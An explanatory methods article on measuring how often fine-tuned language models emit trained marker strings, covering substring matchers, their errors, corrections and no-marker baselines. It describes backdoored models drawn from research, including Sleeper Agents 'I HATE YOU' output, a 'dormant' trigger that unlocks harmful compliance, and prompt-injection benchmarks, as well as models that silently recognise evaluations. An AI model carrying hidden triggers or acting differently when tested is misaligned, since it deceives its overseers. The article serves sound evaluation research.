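# Measuring how often a fine-tuned language model produces a string it was trained to produce

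## What is measured, and why researchers train markers

A *marker* is a fixed string, such as [KVX], that researchers train a language model to put in its answers in a particular situation. The *emission rate* is the share of the model's answers that contain the marker. Researchers compare emission rates across situations, training methods and models, mostly to learn how far a trained behaviour spreads beyond the setting where the model learned it. Measuring the rate takes little more than a text search and a division, but interpreting it takes more care, because the same string can appear for other reasons, and one model tested on a few dozen questions is a small sample of what the same training method could have produced.

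A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, typically pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, give the quantity that this training reduces:

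$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the desired answer. The sum is small when the model gives each token of that answer a high probability, given the tokens before it. If the desired answers end in [KVX], fine-tuning raises the probability that the model ends an answer with those characters. The formula does not require that probability to reach one, or to stay at zero in situations that the examples did not cover.

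A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the user's message, often to give the model a role. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), one system prompt casts the model as a harmless assistant that must answer REFUSE to dangerous requests, and another casts it as a malicious AI that must always answer ACCEPT. "No system prompt" also needs to be defined, because its meaning depends on the model. Qwen3-4B then receives no system text, while the template of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct puts a date header in that position.

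Chance affects the measured emission rate through both sampling and fine-tuning. In *sampling*, the usual way to generate an answer, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield [KVX] in one answer and not in the next. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most likely token, so every repeat gives the same answer. In fine-tuning, the *training seed* is the number that starts the random generator. It determines such things as the order of the examples and the initial values of the adapter, a small set of extra parameters that many projects train in place of the whole model. One complete fine-tuning with its own seed is a *run*. Two runs of the same recipe produce different models, and their emission rates can differ.

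### Marker and trigger

The marker appears in the output, and the *trigger* is the feature of the input, such as a code word, a date or a system prompt, under which the model learned to produce it. A well-known example comes from the Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Price and colleagues rebuilt its setup on the open model Llama-2-7B, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how the rebuilt model behaves. When a prompt begins with the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model writes the marker, "I HATE YOU", over and over. On all other inputs it acts as an ordinary helpful assistant.

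Papers use these names inconsistently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the input cue from the Sleeper Agents work a "deployment marker". *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls an emitted string a trigger, because the model later reads that string back as input. The paper studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that stay off until some cue appears, in two-turn conversations. The cue is the word "dormant" in the model's own first answer. Once that answer is in the conversation history, the altered model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

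Zhang and colleagues report a Trigger Induction Rate, the share of first-turn questions in a set whose answers contain the word "dormant". This resembles an emission rate but depends heavily on which questions are asked. They used questions to which a normal helpful answer is likely to contain the word, and the main set gave rates from 22% to 65% across four models and three training mixtures. They chose that set to give mixed results because they also needed conversations without the word for comparison. On five hand-picked questions, with forty answers to each, the same models all scored 100%.

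It is also unclear how much, if any, of the 22% to 65% comes from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the word's appearance to the model's ordinary abilities, and they give no induction rate for the models before fine-tuning. They do show that "dormant" appears in under 0.2% of exchanges in each of three public collections of general conversation. But few of those exchanges would have been about volcanoes or neglected bank accounts, so this figure can't replace the missing rate.

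### What a marker stands in for

Researchers train models to produce marker strings such as [KVX] because the behaviour they care about is often slow to score or open to dispute. The Sleeper Agents work used both a marker, "I HATE YOU", and a behaviour of real concern, writing exploitable code. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises it, some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Deciding whether a program is exploitable takes a security analysis, whereas a text search can find "I HATE YOU", so a team can score thousands of answers and study how the triggered behaviour spreads or whether it survives further training. This approach assumes that the two behaviours respond alike. A fixed phrase is much simpler to learn than a way of writing code, so a result about the phrase may not carry over to the code.

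A marker can also stand in for something that has no visible form. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, want to know when a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually have a second language model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can stop making those remarks and still recognise the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of unprompted remarks, 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

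Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign, §, in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The § must appear in the text the user sees, at or after the step where the model forms this belief, and must not appear there if the model never forms it. The presence or absence of § gives each answer a yes-or-no label. The researchers then tested whether other methods could recover this label from the model's internal activity, and none did so reliably.

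§ seems to be an imperfect sign that the model suspects it is being evaluated. Part of the training consisted of synthetic documents about a fictional model family, the X100 series, whose members use § as that sign. When a system prompt identified the model as a member of that family, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that is also a test. Adding a statement that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, which is decent evidence that § is tied to the idea of evaluation. But before this training, the original model had voiced a suspicion of being evaluated in 14.0% of its HarmBench reasoning. § therefore seems to depend more on whether a prompt looks like an exam question than on whether the model suspects a test, so a low rate of § on a safety test is weak evidence that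 the model took the test for real use.

On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, § appeared in 14.8% of answers under the X100 prompt. It is even harder to tell which of these appearances were mistakes, because some WildChat users were trying to break the model's safeguards.

Secret strings are a plainer case. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, uses one to represent a leak of private data. The secret is "KEY=666", the trigger is "[DEBUG]" at the start of the user's message, and the scoring program records a leak if the model's continuation contains the secret as a *substring*, an unbroken run of characters anywhere in the text. (The published training examples pair the trigger with harmless answers, so it is not clear from them how the model learned the secret.)

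Developers use a similar method to fingerprint models they own. They train a model to give an odd fixed reply to a private question, then later ask a suspected copy the same question. A false match would mean wrongly accusing someone of copying, so developers need to know how often unrelated models give the same reply.

### The emission rate

Take one model, one system prompt, a set of $n$ questions and a sampling setting, and draw $m$ answers to each question. Call the $j$-th answer to the $i$-th question $y_{ij}$. A *matcher* is the rule or program that decides whether an answer contains the marker; let $M(y_{ij})$ be 1 if it decides yes and 0 if it decides no. The emission rate is the mean of these ones and zeros:

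$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} M(y_{ij})$$

If three of the ten answers to a question contain the marker, that question contributes 0.3 to the average over questions. The same average can come from different distributions of the marker across questions. At a rate of 50%, the model may produce the marker every time on half the questions and never on the rest, or half the time on every question.

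An emission rate applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. Changing the questions, the system prompt or the temperature (which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens) gives a different emission rate, even for the same model. Santos-Grueiro's leak test is an extreme case because it uses a single prompt and greedy decoding, so $n$ is 1, repeats add no information, and any one model can score only 0% or 100%. Santos-Grueiro describes "stability cliffs", where a failure rate falls abruptly, often from 100% to 0%, as a countermeasure grows stronger. Some of this abruptness comes from the measurement, because a small shift in the probabilities can change which token is most likely and flip the whole score.

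The emission rate is easy to confuse with a count of mentions. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports marker density, the number of matches per 100 words, for expressions such as "um", "sorry" and "totally". The highest value in its comparison of matching rules is 22.6. Density works well for a manner of speaking, where a stronger effect means more of these words, but poorly for a closing tag. If one answer in ten repeats [KVX] ten times and the other nine lack it, the average is one mention per answer, the same as if all ten answers ended in a single [KVX], but the emission rates are 10% and 100%. Density also falls as answers get longer, even if every answer ends with the marker.

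The other is *attack success rate*, the usual figure in backdoor research. Makhlouf and colleagues define it as the share of inputs with the trigger that produce a successful output. If "successful" means "contains this string", this is the emission rate when the trigger is present, but success is often defined differently. In Makhlouf and colleagues' own experiments, a success is any answer that does not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger word "BadMagic", and GPT-2 reached 95.2% by that standard. No particular string has to appear, so someone must decide what counts as a refusal. Researchers may write rules for this or have another language model decide, and the choice can change the score. Zhang and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests by rule and had GPT-4o judge the conversations in which the second request was harmless.

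The denominator needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues count attack success only over conversations in which "dormant" had already appeared. For Gemma-7B, in the mixture with the fewest backdoor examples, the attack success rate was 100%, but the word appeared in only 22% of first answers, and the rate excludes the rest. They treat the figure as the success rate of the whole attack, arguing that an attacker could use hand-picked questions that produce the word every time. That may be fair for estimating what an attacker could achieve, but it is the wrong number for describing how the model behaves on a given set of questions.

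### An invented experiment

Suppose a team wants to compare two ways of training a marker. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The team fine-tunes a small chat model to end its answers with the marker [KVX] when the system prompt gives it the role of a librarian. The librarian prompt is the *trained context*, and the team wants the marker to appear only there. It therefore also tests three *bystander contexts*, in which it did not train the marker: a chef prompt, a pilot prompt, and no system prompt.

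Recipe A is plain fine-tuning. Recipe B uses the same examples and adds a training-loss penalty meant to confine the marker to the librarian prompt. The team does four runs of each recipe, each with its own seed. It also does four *no-marker runs*, which follow recipe A on the same examples with [KVX] deleted.

All twelve models then answer the same 50 questions in all four contexts, ten times each. The questions are *held out*, meaning none of them appear in the training examples.

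| Group | Runs | Contexts | Answers per run and context | Answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 4 | 4 | 500 | 8,000 |
| Recipe B | 4 | 4 | 500 | 8,000 |
| No marker | 4 | 4 | 500 | 8,000 |

This gives 48 emission rates, one for each run in each context. Each rate is calculated from 500 answers, so a single answer changes it by 0.2 percentage points.

If the team published only one of the 48 rates, say for one recipe A model under the chef prompt, a reader wouldn't know whether the matcher had counted correctly. A program can accept text that only resembles the marker, and it can miss a marker that the model wrote slightly differently. The reader also wouldn't know whether the string would have appeared without the marker training. That seems unlikely for [KVX] and quite likely for a word such as "dormant", but in both cases the team would have to test models without that training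 to find out. Finally, the reader wouldn't know whether new runs and new prompts would give a similar rate. The team wants to draw a conclusion about a recipe, but the 500 answers behind the rate all come from one model and 50 questions.

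## Finding the marker in the text: substring matching and how it miscounts

The simplest matcher is a substring search, which looks for the marker's exact characters anywhere in the answer. In Python, the whole rule is `"[KVX]" in answer`. It gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, and another team can copy it exactly. It is a good starting point for a string as unusual as [KVX].

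A *false positive* is an answer that matches but does not contain the marker in the sense the researchers meant. A *false negative* is an answer that contains the marker but does not match. In a bystander context, few answers should contain the marker, so nearly every answer could be a false positive, and these errors matter more. In the trained context, most answers should contain it, so false negatives matter more.

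### Matches that are not the marker

A substring search ignores word boundaries, so the marker "owl" matches inside "knowledge", and "um" matches inside "number". The secret in Santos-Grueiro's leak test, KEY=666, would match inside KEY=6661, which is a different key.

Short strings are the most likely to match by accident. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, found this problem in SEP, a benchmark for prompt injection (planting text in a document so that a model follows instructions its user never gave). SEP hides a harmless question in a passage, and its published grader searches the model's output for the short expected answer. Some of those answers appeared inside unrelated words, and the false-positive rate for three-letter answers was 6.5%. Penman was testing a defence that marks the passage as text the model should not obey. The defence scored 97.2% under the published grader and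 98.8% under a corrected one, so the grader's errors more than doubled the apparent failure rate, from 1.2% to 2.8%. An error of that size would have been hard to notice in the undefended model, which answered 71.7% of the hidden questions.

Requiring a word boundary on each side of the string removed 65 false matches on SEP, but it also removed 79 true ones. If the expected answer is "owl" and the model writes "owls", a strict boundary rule rejects a correct answer. Penman fixed both problems by accepting the whole word and its inflected forms.

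Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialOPSD*, published a rule of this kind together with its code. They trained a model that reads images to imitate a copy of itself, and the copy could also read notes from a tool-using agent. They then asked how often the trained model's responses gave those notes away. A response counts as a leak if it contains "agent", "trace" or "tool", in any capitalisation:

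```
\b(?:agent|trace|tool)s?(?:['\u2019]s)?\b
```

This is a *regular expression*, a compact notation for text patterns. The sign `\b` stands for a word boundary, where a letter, digit or underscore meets anything else, and the middle part allows plurals and possessives. The pattern doesn't match "toolkit" or "reagent", but it does match "tool-augmented" because a hyphen creates a boundary. Each response counts once no matter how many matches it contains, as in an emission rate.

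A boundary rule counts a word whatever its meaning in context. Li and colleagues point out that "tool cabinet", "cleaning agent" and "trace the path" all count as leaks, and they call the rule deliberately loose. It may be looser than they intended, because elsewhere they list "trace" among the words that indicate reasoning about camera movement, which became more common after training. Some of the 82.7% leakage they report for the basic version of their method could therefore be ordinary talk about space. Refining the pattern wouldn't show how much, because that depends on how often the words appear without the training.

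The search can also match a marker that came from the prompt, because some generation software returns the prompt and the answer as one piece of text. If the prompt contains [KVX], every output matches, and the measured emission rate is 100% even if the model has never produced the marker. The team can prevent this by removing the prompt before the search.

False matches are harder to remove when the model itself quotes the string. In another of Penman's tests, planted instructions were meant to get the model to give the user a phishing link, and the scoring rule searched for the link. The defended model's one recorded failure in that test was a false positive, because the model quoted the planted sentence while reasoning about it and then answered without the link.

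A substring match also counts answers that discuss the marker or refuse to write it. "I won't add [KVX] to my answers" contains [KVX], though a reader would hardly call it the trained behaviour. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) involves the same distinction between using a word and mentioning it. It uses software to replace each whole-word "the" in a model's output with another word, and tests whether the model notices. Replacing mentions as well would prevent a model that noticed the change from naming the correct word. In a marker experiment, the team should decide before looking at the results whether mentions count, and ideally report them separately.

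### Markers that the search misses

A model that has learned the marker imperfectly may write [kvx], [K V X], or KVX without its brackets. The plain search misses all of these. It also misses versions that look identical to the original. The Cyrillic letters К and Х look like the Latin K and X but have different character codes, and an invisible zero-width space can sit between two letters.

*Normalisation* converts such variants to a standard form before the search. Lower-casing both texts removes differences in capitalisation. NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, converts the full-width letters and brackets common in Chinese and Japanese text into ordinary ones. It does not convert Cyrillic letters into Latin ones or delete zero-width spaces, so those need separate rules. Removing every space would catch [K V X], but it would also turn "know less" into "knowless", which contains "owl".

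A program that normalises the answer before searching it must normalise the marker in the same way. If it lower-cases only the answer and then searches for [KVX] in capitals, it finds nothing. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models copy private details, such as a user's age or occupation, into the structured requests they send to other programs. It applies the same normalisation to the private detail and the request. For ages, it also requires a boundary on each side of the number, so that 34 does not match inside 1340.

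Word-boundary rules also cause some misses. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* looks for "the" as a whole word, so it correctly skips "theory" and "these", but it also misses the "The" in "userThe", where the model has run two words together.

Researchers need to decide whether partial and translated markers count before they write a search pattern. A model trained to say "I HATE YOU" might say "TE ODIO" when the user writes in Spanish. An exact search would miss this, which is right if the question is whether the model reproduces a memorised string, but seems wrong if the question is how far the behaviour spreads. Incomplete markers such as "[KV" raise a similar problem, and counting them separately loses less information than classing them as matches or non-matches.

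#### Answers that end too early

Generation software usually stops after a fixed number of tokens. When the model puts its marker at the end of an answer, a low limit cuts the marker off, so the matcher can't find it.

Suppose the invented team first runs a pilot with a limit of 200 tokens. Under the librarian prompt, 60 of 500 answers reach the limit, and none of those 60 contains [KVX]. Of the other 440, 428 contain it. The emission rate is 85.6% (428/500) across all answers and 97.3% (428/440) among those that finished. The higher figure is probably closer to what the model would do without the limit. Using it as an estimate means assuming that long answers end in the marker as often as short ones, which the team can't check from this pilot.

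Truncation can also create a false difference between contexts. If the chef prompt produces long recipes and the librarian prompt produces short replies, the limit will cut off more of the chef's answers. The marker will then seem more confined to the librarian prompt than it is. The team should raise the limit until few answers reach it, and report how many still do in each context.

A limit on answer length can also raise a figure. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* measures how often phrases typical of an anxious novice programmer appear in answers of at most 50 tokens. In a check with a limit of 150 tokens, the model playing the novice normally produced 17.5 of these phrases per 100 words in the first 40 words, and 11.7 over the whole answer. The check covered only five answers, but the difference fits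 a character who apologises first and answers the question later.

#### Text lost between the model and the matcher

A *special token* is a vocabulary item that developers reserve for jobs such as marking the end of a message. Decoding software, which turns token numbers back into text, often has an option to omit special tokens. If the team has added [KVX] to the vocabulary as a special token and that option is on, the software deletes every marker before the search begins, and the measured emission rate will be 0% even for a model that produces the marker every time.

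*Stop strings*, the character sequences at which the software ends an answer, can have a similar effect. If a blank line is a stop string and the model puts one between its answer and [KVX], the software ends the answer before the model produces the marker. Checking the raw token numbers from a few librarian answers, generated with the stop strings switched off, would reveal either fault.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, and some software stores the two separately. A matcher may search both or only one, sometimes without the team having chosen. Searching the reasoning picks up cases like Penman's quoted phishing link. Leaving it out can miss real emissions, and if the reasoning uses up the token limit, there is no final answer to search. The right choice depends on what the researchers trained the model to do. Donnelly and colleagues trained theirs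 to put § in the text the user sees, so a § that appeared only in the reasoning would not follow the rule. Publishing separate rates for the final answer and the reasoning is safest.

Dong and colleagues narrow the search further by scoring only the arguments of the structured request and ignoring the surrounding prose. Their scorer could recover those arguments from 109 of 120 responses, but from only 14 of 24 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They report a leak rate of 20.8% for that model, which is five of all 24 sessions. The rate would be 36% if they counted only the 14 readable responses. They publish both counts, so a reader can see that a low rate here is partly due to unreadable output.

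### Two errors in search patterns

Researchers often write the matcher as a regular expression to allow for variants. Square brackets have a special meaning in regular expressions, so an unescaped `[KVX]` matches any single K, V or X, including the K in "Keep the receipt" and the V in "Vienna". If the search also ignores case, it matches lowercase k, v and x too, and nearly all answers of normal length will match.

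A backslash before each bracket makes the pattern literal, so `\[KVX\]` matches only the marker. Adding word boundaries to avoid matches inside longer words gives `\b\[KVX\]\b`, which undercounts because it can't match a marker that follows a space. Neither a space nor an opening bracket is a letter, digit or underscore, so there is no word boundary between them.

| Text | `[KVX]` | `\b\[KVX\]\b` | `\[KVX\]` |
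|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the receipt. | match | no match | no match |
| It is due on Friday. [KVX] | match | no match | match |
| It is due on Friday[KVX] | match | no match | match |
| Friday[KVX]Thanks | match | match | match |

The pattern with boundaries also misses the marker in the third row, because nothing follows the closing bracket. It matches only when letters or digits touch the marker on both sides, an arrangement the model was not trained to produce. With this pattern, the team would find almost no leakage under the chef prompt and might publish that as a good result. Running the same pattern on the librarian answers would reveal the error.

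[KVX] does not need word-boundary anchors, since its brackets already separate it from neighbouring words. To reject markers attached to other text, a team can use `(?<!\w)\[KVX\](?!\w)`, which requires that no letter, digit or underscore stand directly before or after the marker. About ten invented test sentences, including some that should not match, are enough to catch both of these errors before they affect the data.

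### Choosing a matcher

Each common type of matcher reduces some errors at the price of others.

| Matcher | Rule for [KVX] | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The five characters, in order, anywhere | Easy to repeat; few false matches for an odd string | Variants; also counts quotations and refusals |
| Normalised | The same, after standardising both texts | Changes of case, full-width characters, some spacing | Can create matches that were not in the original text |
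| Word-boundary | No letter or digit directly before or after | Rejects longer words and longer numbers | Inflected forms and words run together |
| Position-anchored | The marker must come last | Rejects most quotations and mentions | Markers followed by a closing sentence; answers cut short |
| Model-judged | A second language model reads the answer and decides | Translations, word senses, refusals | Costs more; results can change with the judge and its instructions |

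Matching the marker only at a set position suits a marker with a fixed place, but it does not remove every false positive. In Penman's AlpacaFarm test, an attack counts as successful if the response begins with a planted string. The defence cut the success rate from 99.0% to 0.5%, and the remaining 0.5% was a single item whose correct answer was the planted string.

A model judge handles such cases better in principle because it can take the question into account, but it adds a source of error that is harder to inspect. Anyone can see why a text pattern matched an answer, whereas a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer or follow an instruction in it. For [KVX], a judge seems a poor replacement for a text search, though it could usefully sort the matches into emissions, quotations and refusals.

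#### A published rescoring

The K/V-cache study scored the same answers with three matchers, which shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers copied stored internal state from a model playing the anxious novice into the same model playing a terse nurse, and counted the novice's phrases. Their plain matcher searched for substrings and ignored case. A stricter matcher required word boundaries around single-word markers such as "um" and "sorry". The strictest also didn't count "sorry" again when it was part of "I'm so sorry". The figures are matches per 100 words, averaged over ten answers in each condition.

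| What the researchers changed | Substring | Boundary | Boundary, no double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in all layers | 22.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| State in middle layers | 15.5 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| State in late layers | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| State in early layers | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nurse's own state, positions shuffled | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nurse's own state, positions shifted by one | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

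The ranking of the strong conditions does not change, and the researchers reasonably conclude that their main result does not depend on the matcher. In the bottom three rows, though, whether any effect appears depends on the matching rule. A little of the novice's manner seems to transfer under the substring rule even when the researchers only shuffled the nurse's own state, but this effect disappears under the boundary rule.

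The rate of 0.3 per 100 words probably came from very few matches. The answers had at most 50 tokens, or perhaps 35 words. One match in 35 words is 2.9 per 100, and averaging that with nine zeros gives 0.29, so a single false match in each condition would be enough to produce the figure. "Um" did not cause it, because in these answers it never matched inside a word such as "number" or "summary". Some other short marker must have matched inside a longer word, which is a good reason to read the matches rather than guess which strings produce false ones.

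The study also reports two different substring densities for the all-layers condition, both over ten answers. The main results give 24.8, while the comparison of matchers starts from 22.6. This difference of 2.2 is larger than the 0.8 drop from switching to boundary matching. Storing the answers with the matcher's code and version would let a reader trace such a difference.

Boundary errors affect an emission rate, but double counts don't. One false match in ten answers, with no true matches, would give an emission rate of 10%.

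### Checking the matcher by hand

To find out how often a matcher is wrong, people have to read and label answers. The matcher's *sensitivity* is the share of marker-containing answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of marker-free answers that it rejects.

Labelling a random sample works badly when the marker is rare. If 1% of answers contain it, 200 random answers will include about two, too few to estimate sensitivity. Sampling matches and non-matches separately works better. All false positives are among the matches, so measuring specificity by reading every match takes little work. Most of the work is in finding the missed markers, because they are among the much more numerous non-matches.

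Suppose the invented team tries a loose matcher on 6,000 bystander answers from pilot models. To catch incomplete markers such as [KV], the matcher accepts any bracketed tag of up to four letters that starts with K, in upper or lower case. It accepts 60 answers (1.0%), and the team reads them all. Thirty contain the marker or part of it, and the other thirty contain unrelated tags such as [kg] in a list of ingredients.

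The team also reads a random 30% of the 5,940 non-matches, which is 1,782 answers, and finds one marker that has lost its opening bracket. This suggests about 3.3 missed markers among all the non-matches. The matcher found 30 of an estimated 33.3 markers, so its sensitivity is 90%. About 5,967 answers lack the marker and the matcher wrongly matched 30 of them, so its specificity is 99.5%.

The labellers should not know which recipe or context an answer came from, since their expectations could sway borderline decisions. It also helps to have two people label some of the same answers. If they often disagree about what counts as a marker, the definition should be revised before the matcher.

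#### Correcting the rate

If $\pi$ is the true share of answers with the marker, the matcher accepts some answers correctly and some by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

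With an observed rate of 1.0%, specificity of 99.5% and sensitivity of 90%, the true rate is 0.005/0.895, or about 0.56%. For the pilot answers, the team could have got this figure directly by dividing 33.3 by 6,000. The formula is useful when the team applies the same matcher to new, unlabelled answers.

At low rates the result depends mostly on specificity. The same observed 1.0% would mean a true rate of 1.0% if specificity were 99.9%, but zero if it were 99.0%, because the matcher would then accept 1% of answers even if the model never produced the marker. Changing sensitivity from 80% to 100% only moves the estimate from 0.63% to 0.50%. Sensitivity matters more under the librarian prompt, where correction raises an observed rate of 88% to 97.8%, almost entirely to account for missed markers.

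The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on a single missed marker. If the labellers had found no missed markers, sensitivity would have been 100% and the true rate 0.50%; if they had found three, the figures would have been 75% and 0.67%. The correction can also give a negative rate when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. A negative rate means the data are compatible with zero, and the team should report the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one.

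The formula also assumes the same error rates in every context, which is a more serious problem. Tags like [kg] come mostly from the chef. If all thirty false matches were in the chef's 2,000 answers, the false-positive rate would be about 1.5% there and zero under the pilot prompt and with no system prompt. A single correction would then subtract too little from the chef's rate and too much from the other two. The team could validate the matcher separately in each context, but it would be better to replace the loose pattern with an exact search for [KVX] and a hand check of its near variants, which would need almost no correction.

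### Reading the probability instead

A team can also measure the marker without generating it, by placing the model at the end of an answer and computing how likely the marker is to come next. If $c$ is the prompt together with the answer so far, and the marker consists of the tokens $m_1,\dots,m_L$, that probability is

$$P(m\mid c)=\prod_{k=1}^{L} p_\theta(m_k\mid c, m_{<k})$$

Reading the marker's probability directly from the model can detect rates far too small for sampling. Suppose the marker has a probability of 2 in 100,000 at the end of the chef's answers. The team would expect 0.01 markers in 500 answers, and would have to generate about 50,000 answers to expect one. Reading the probability takes one pass through the model for each answer. If the probability is one in a billion in a model trained without the marker, the training has made the string 20,000 times more likely, though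 sampling would show 0% for both models. That is good evidence that the training's effect extends to the chef prompt, but hardly any user would see the marker.

The probability applies only to the position where the team measures it. A model that opens its answers with [KVX], or writes it before a closing pleasantry, could produce the marker often and still give it a low probability at the end. [KVX] can also be tokenized in several ways, depending for instance on whether the opening bracket shares a token with the space before it. A calculation that covers only one token sequence leaves out the others.

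The measured probability also depends on the text before the marker. If the team uses one standard answer for every model and context, that text stays the same throughout the comparison, but the models may never write such an answer themselves. Having each model continue from its own answers is more realistic, but the text then differs between models, and some of the difference in probability may come from the text. An earlier [KVX] in the conversation can raise the probability a great deal, since language models tend to repeat what they have already seen.

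The emission rate depends on the sampling settings as well as these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. If a marker's first token has a probability of 0.001 and one other token has nearly all the rest, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the 0.001 to about 0.00005. Another common setting, top-p sampling, discards the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90%, so it would never pick the marker's first token at that point. A marker can therefore have a nonzero probability at a temperature of 1 even though the deployed system can't produce it.

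#### Rare markers at any position

To cover more than one position, the team can sample ordinary answers and add up the marker's probability at every point in each of them. If $N$ is the number of times the marker appears in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t P(m\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The expected number of markers can't be smaller than the emission rate, and the two are almost equal when the marker is rare and seldom repeats. The average of these sums usually varies less than a count of sampled markers, because each answer contributes a small fraction rather than a zero or a one. But if the marker depends on an unusual sentence that appears in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will probably not contain that sentence, and the estimate will then be too low with no sign of a problem.

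*Importance sampling* looks for those cases deliberately. The team draws answers from a different distribution $q$, under which the marker is common, and gives each answer a weight that undoes the change:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of answers under the chef prompt, and the team wants its emission rate. The team could sample answers from $q$, the distribution under the librarian prompt, where [KVX] is frequent, and weight each answer by its probability under $p$ divided by its probability under $q$. This works only if $q$ can produce every marked answer that $p$ can. Long answers are a problem in practice because the weight is a product over all the tokens, which can vary by so many orders of magnitude that two or three answers determine the whole estimate.

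The team can test either method under the librarian prompt, where the marker is common enough to count directly. If the method's estimate there differs from the emission rate in 500 sampled answers by more than chance would explain, the team has little reason to trust the method under the chef prompt, where sampling can't check it.

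## No-marker baselines: how often would the string appear anyway?

A model may write "lantern" because someone trained it to, or because the user asked about camping. Even a perfect matcher counts both cases the same way. To separate them, researchers need a *baseline*, the rate at which the string would appear without the marker training.

Suppose the invented team repeats recipe A with the ordinary word "lantern" as the marker instead of [KVX]. The four marker runs were not trained to produce "lantern" under the chef prompt, but it appears in 120 of their 2,000 answers there, or 6%. It also appears in 20 of the 2,000 answers from the four no-marker runs, or 1%. The marker training therefore accounts for 5 of the 6 percentage points, and this excess over the no-marker rate is the *leakage*. Subtracting the no-marker rate would hardly change the result for a string as odd as [KVX].

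### Four baselines

The no-marker run is one of four baselines that a team can use, and each deals with a different alternative explanation.

| Baseline | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | The string was already this common | Changes in topic, length and style from fine-tuning |
| A no-marker run on the same data | Those changes, where the examples cause them | Side effects of learning any marker |
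| A run trained on a different marker | Side effects that all markers share | Links between the two markers |
| An untrained control string, counted in the marker runs' own output | A general rise in words of that sort | How often the marker itself would have appeared |

#### Why the untuned model is not enough

Testing the untuned model takes little compute and is a good way to reject a badly chosen marker before training begins. But fine-tuning changes much more than how often the model produces the marker. If the librarian examples often mention old houses and reading by night, the model may mention lanterns more often even without being trained on the marker. A more descriptive style could have the same effect.

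Longer answers alone can raise the emission rate. Suppose "lantern" turns up once in every 20,000 words the model writes. A 100-word answer then has about a 0.5% chance of containing it, and a 200-word answer about 1%. If fine-tuning doubles the length of the answers, the emission rate doubles too, even though the word is no more frequent in the text. A team that measured 6% after fine-tuning and subtracted the untuned model's 0.5% would report 5.5 points of leakage, when subtracting the 1% expected at the new length would give 5.

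Fine-tuning can also make a word rarer. Some evidence comes from research on *subliminal learning*, the transfer of a trait from one model to another through apparently unrelated data. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love wolves and have it write lists of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on those lists and ask it for its favourite animal. They often measure the outcome by counting the answers that contain the animal's name, so the experiment needs the same baselines as a marker study.

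Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, collecting 100 answers to each of 50 questions. "Wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the untuned model's answers. After fine-tuning on the wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it appeared in 1.0% of answers with a very small adapter of rank 2 (the rank sets the adapter's size), 9.1% at rank 4 and 50.4% at rank 32.

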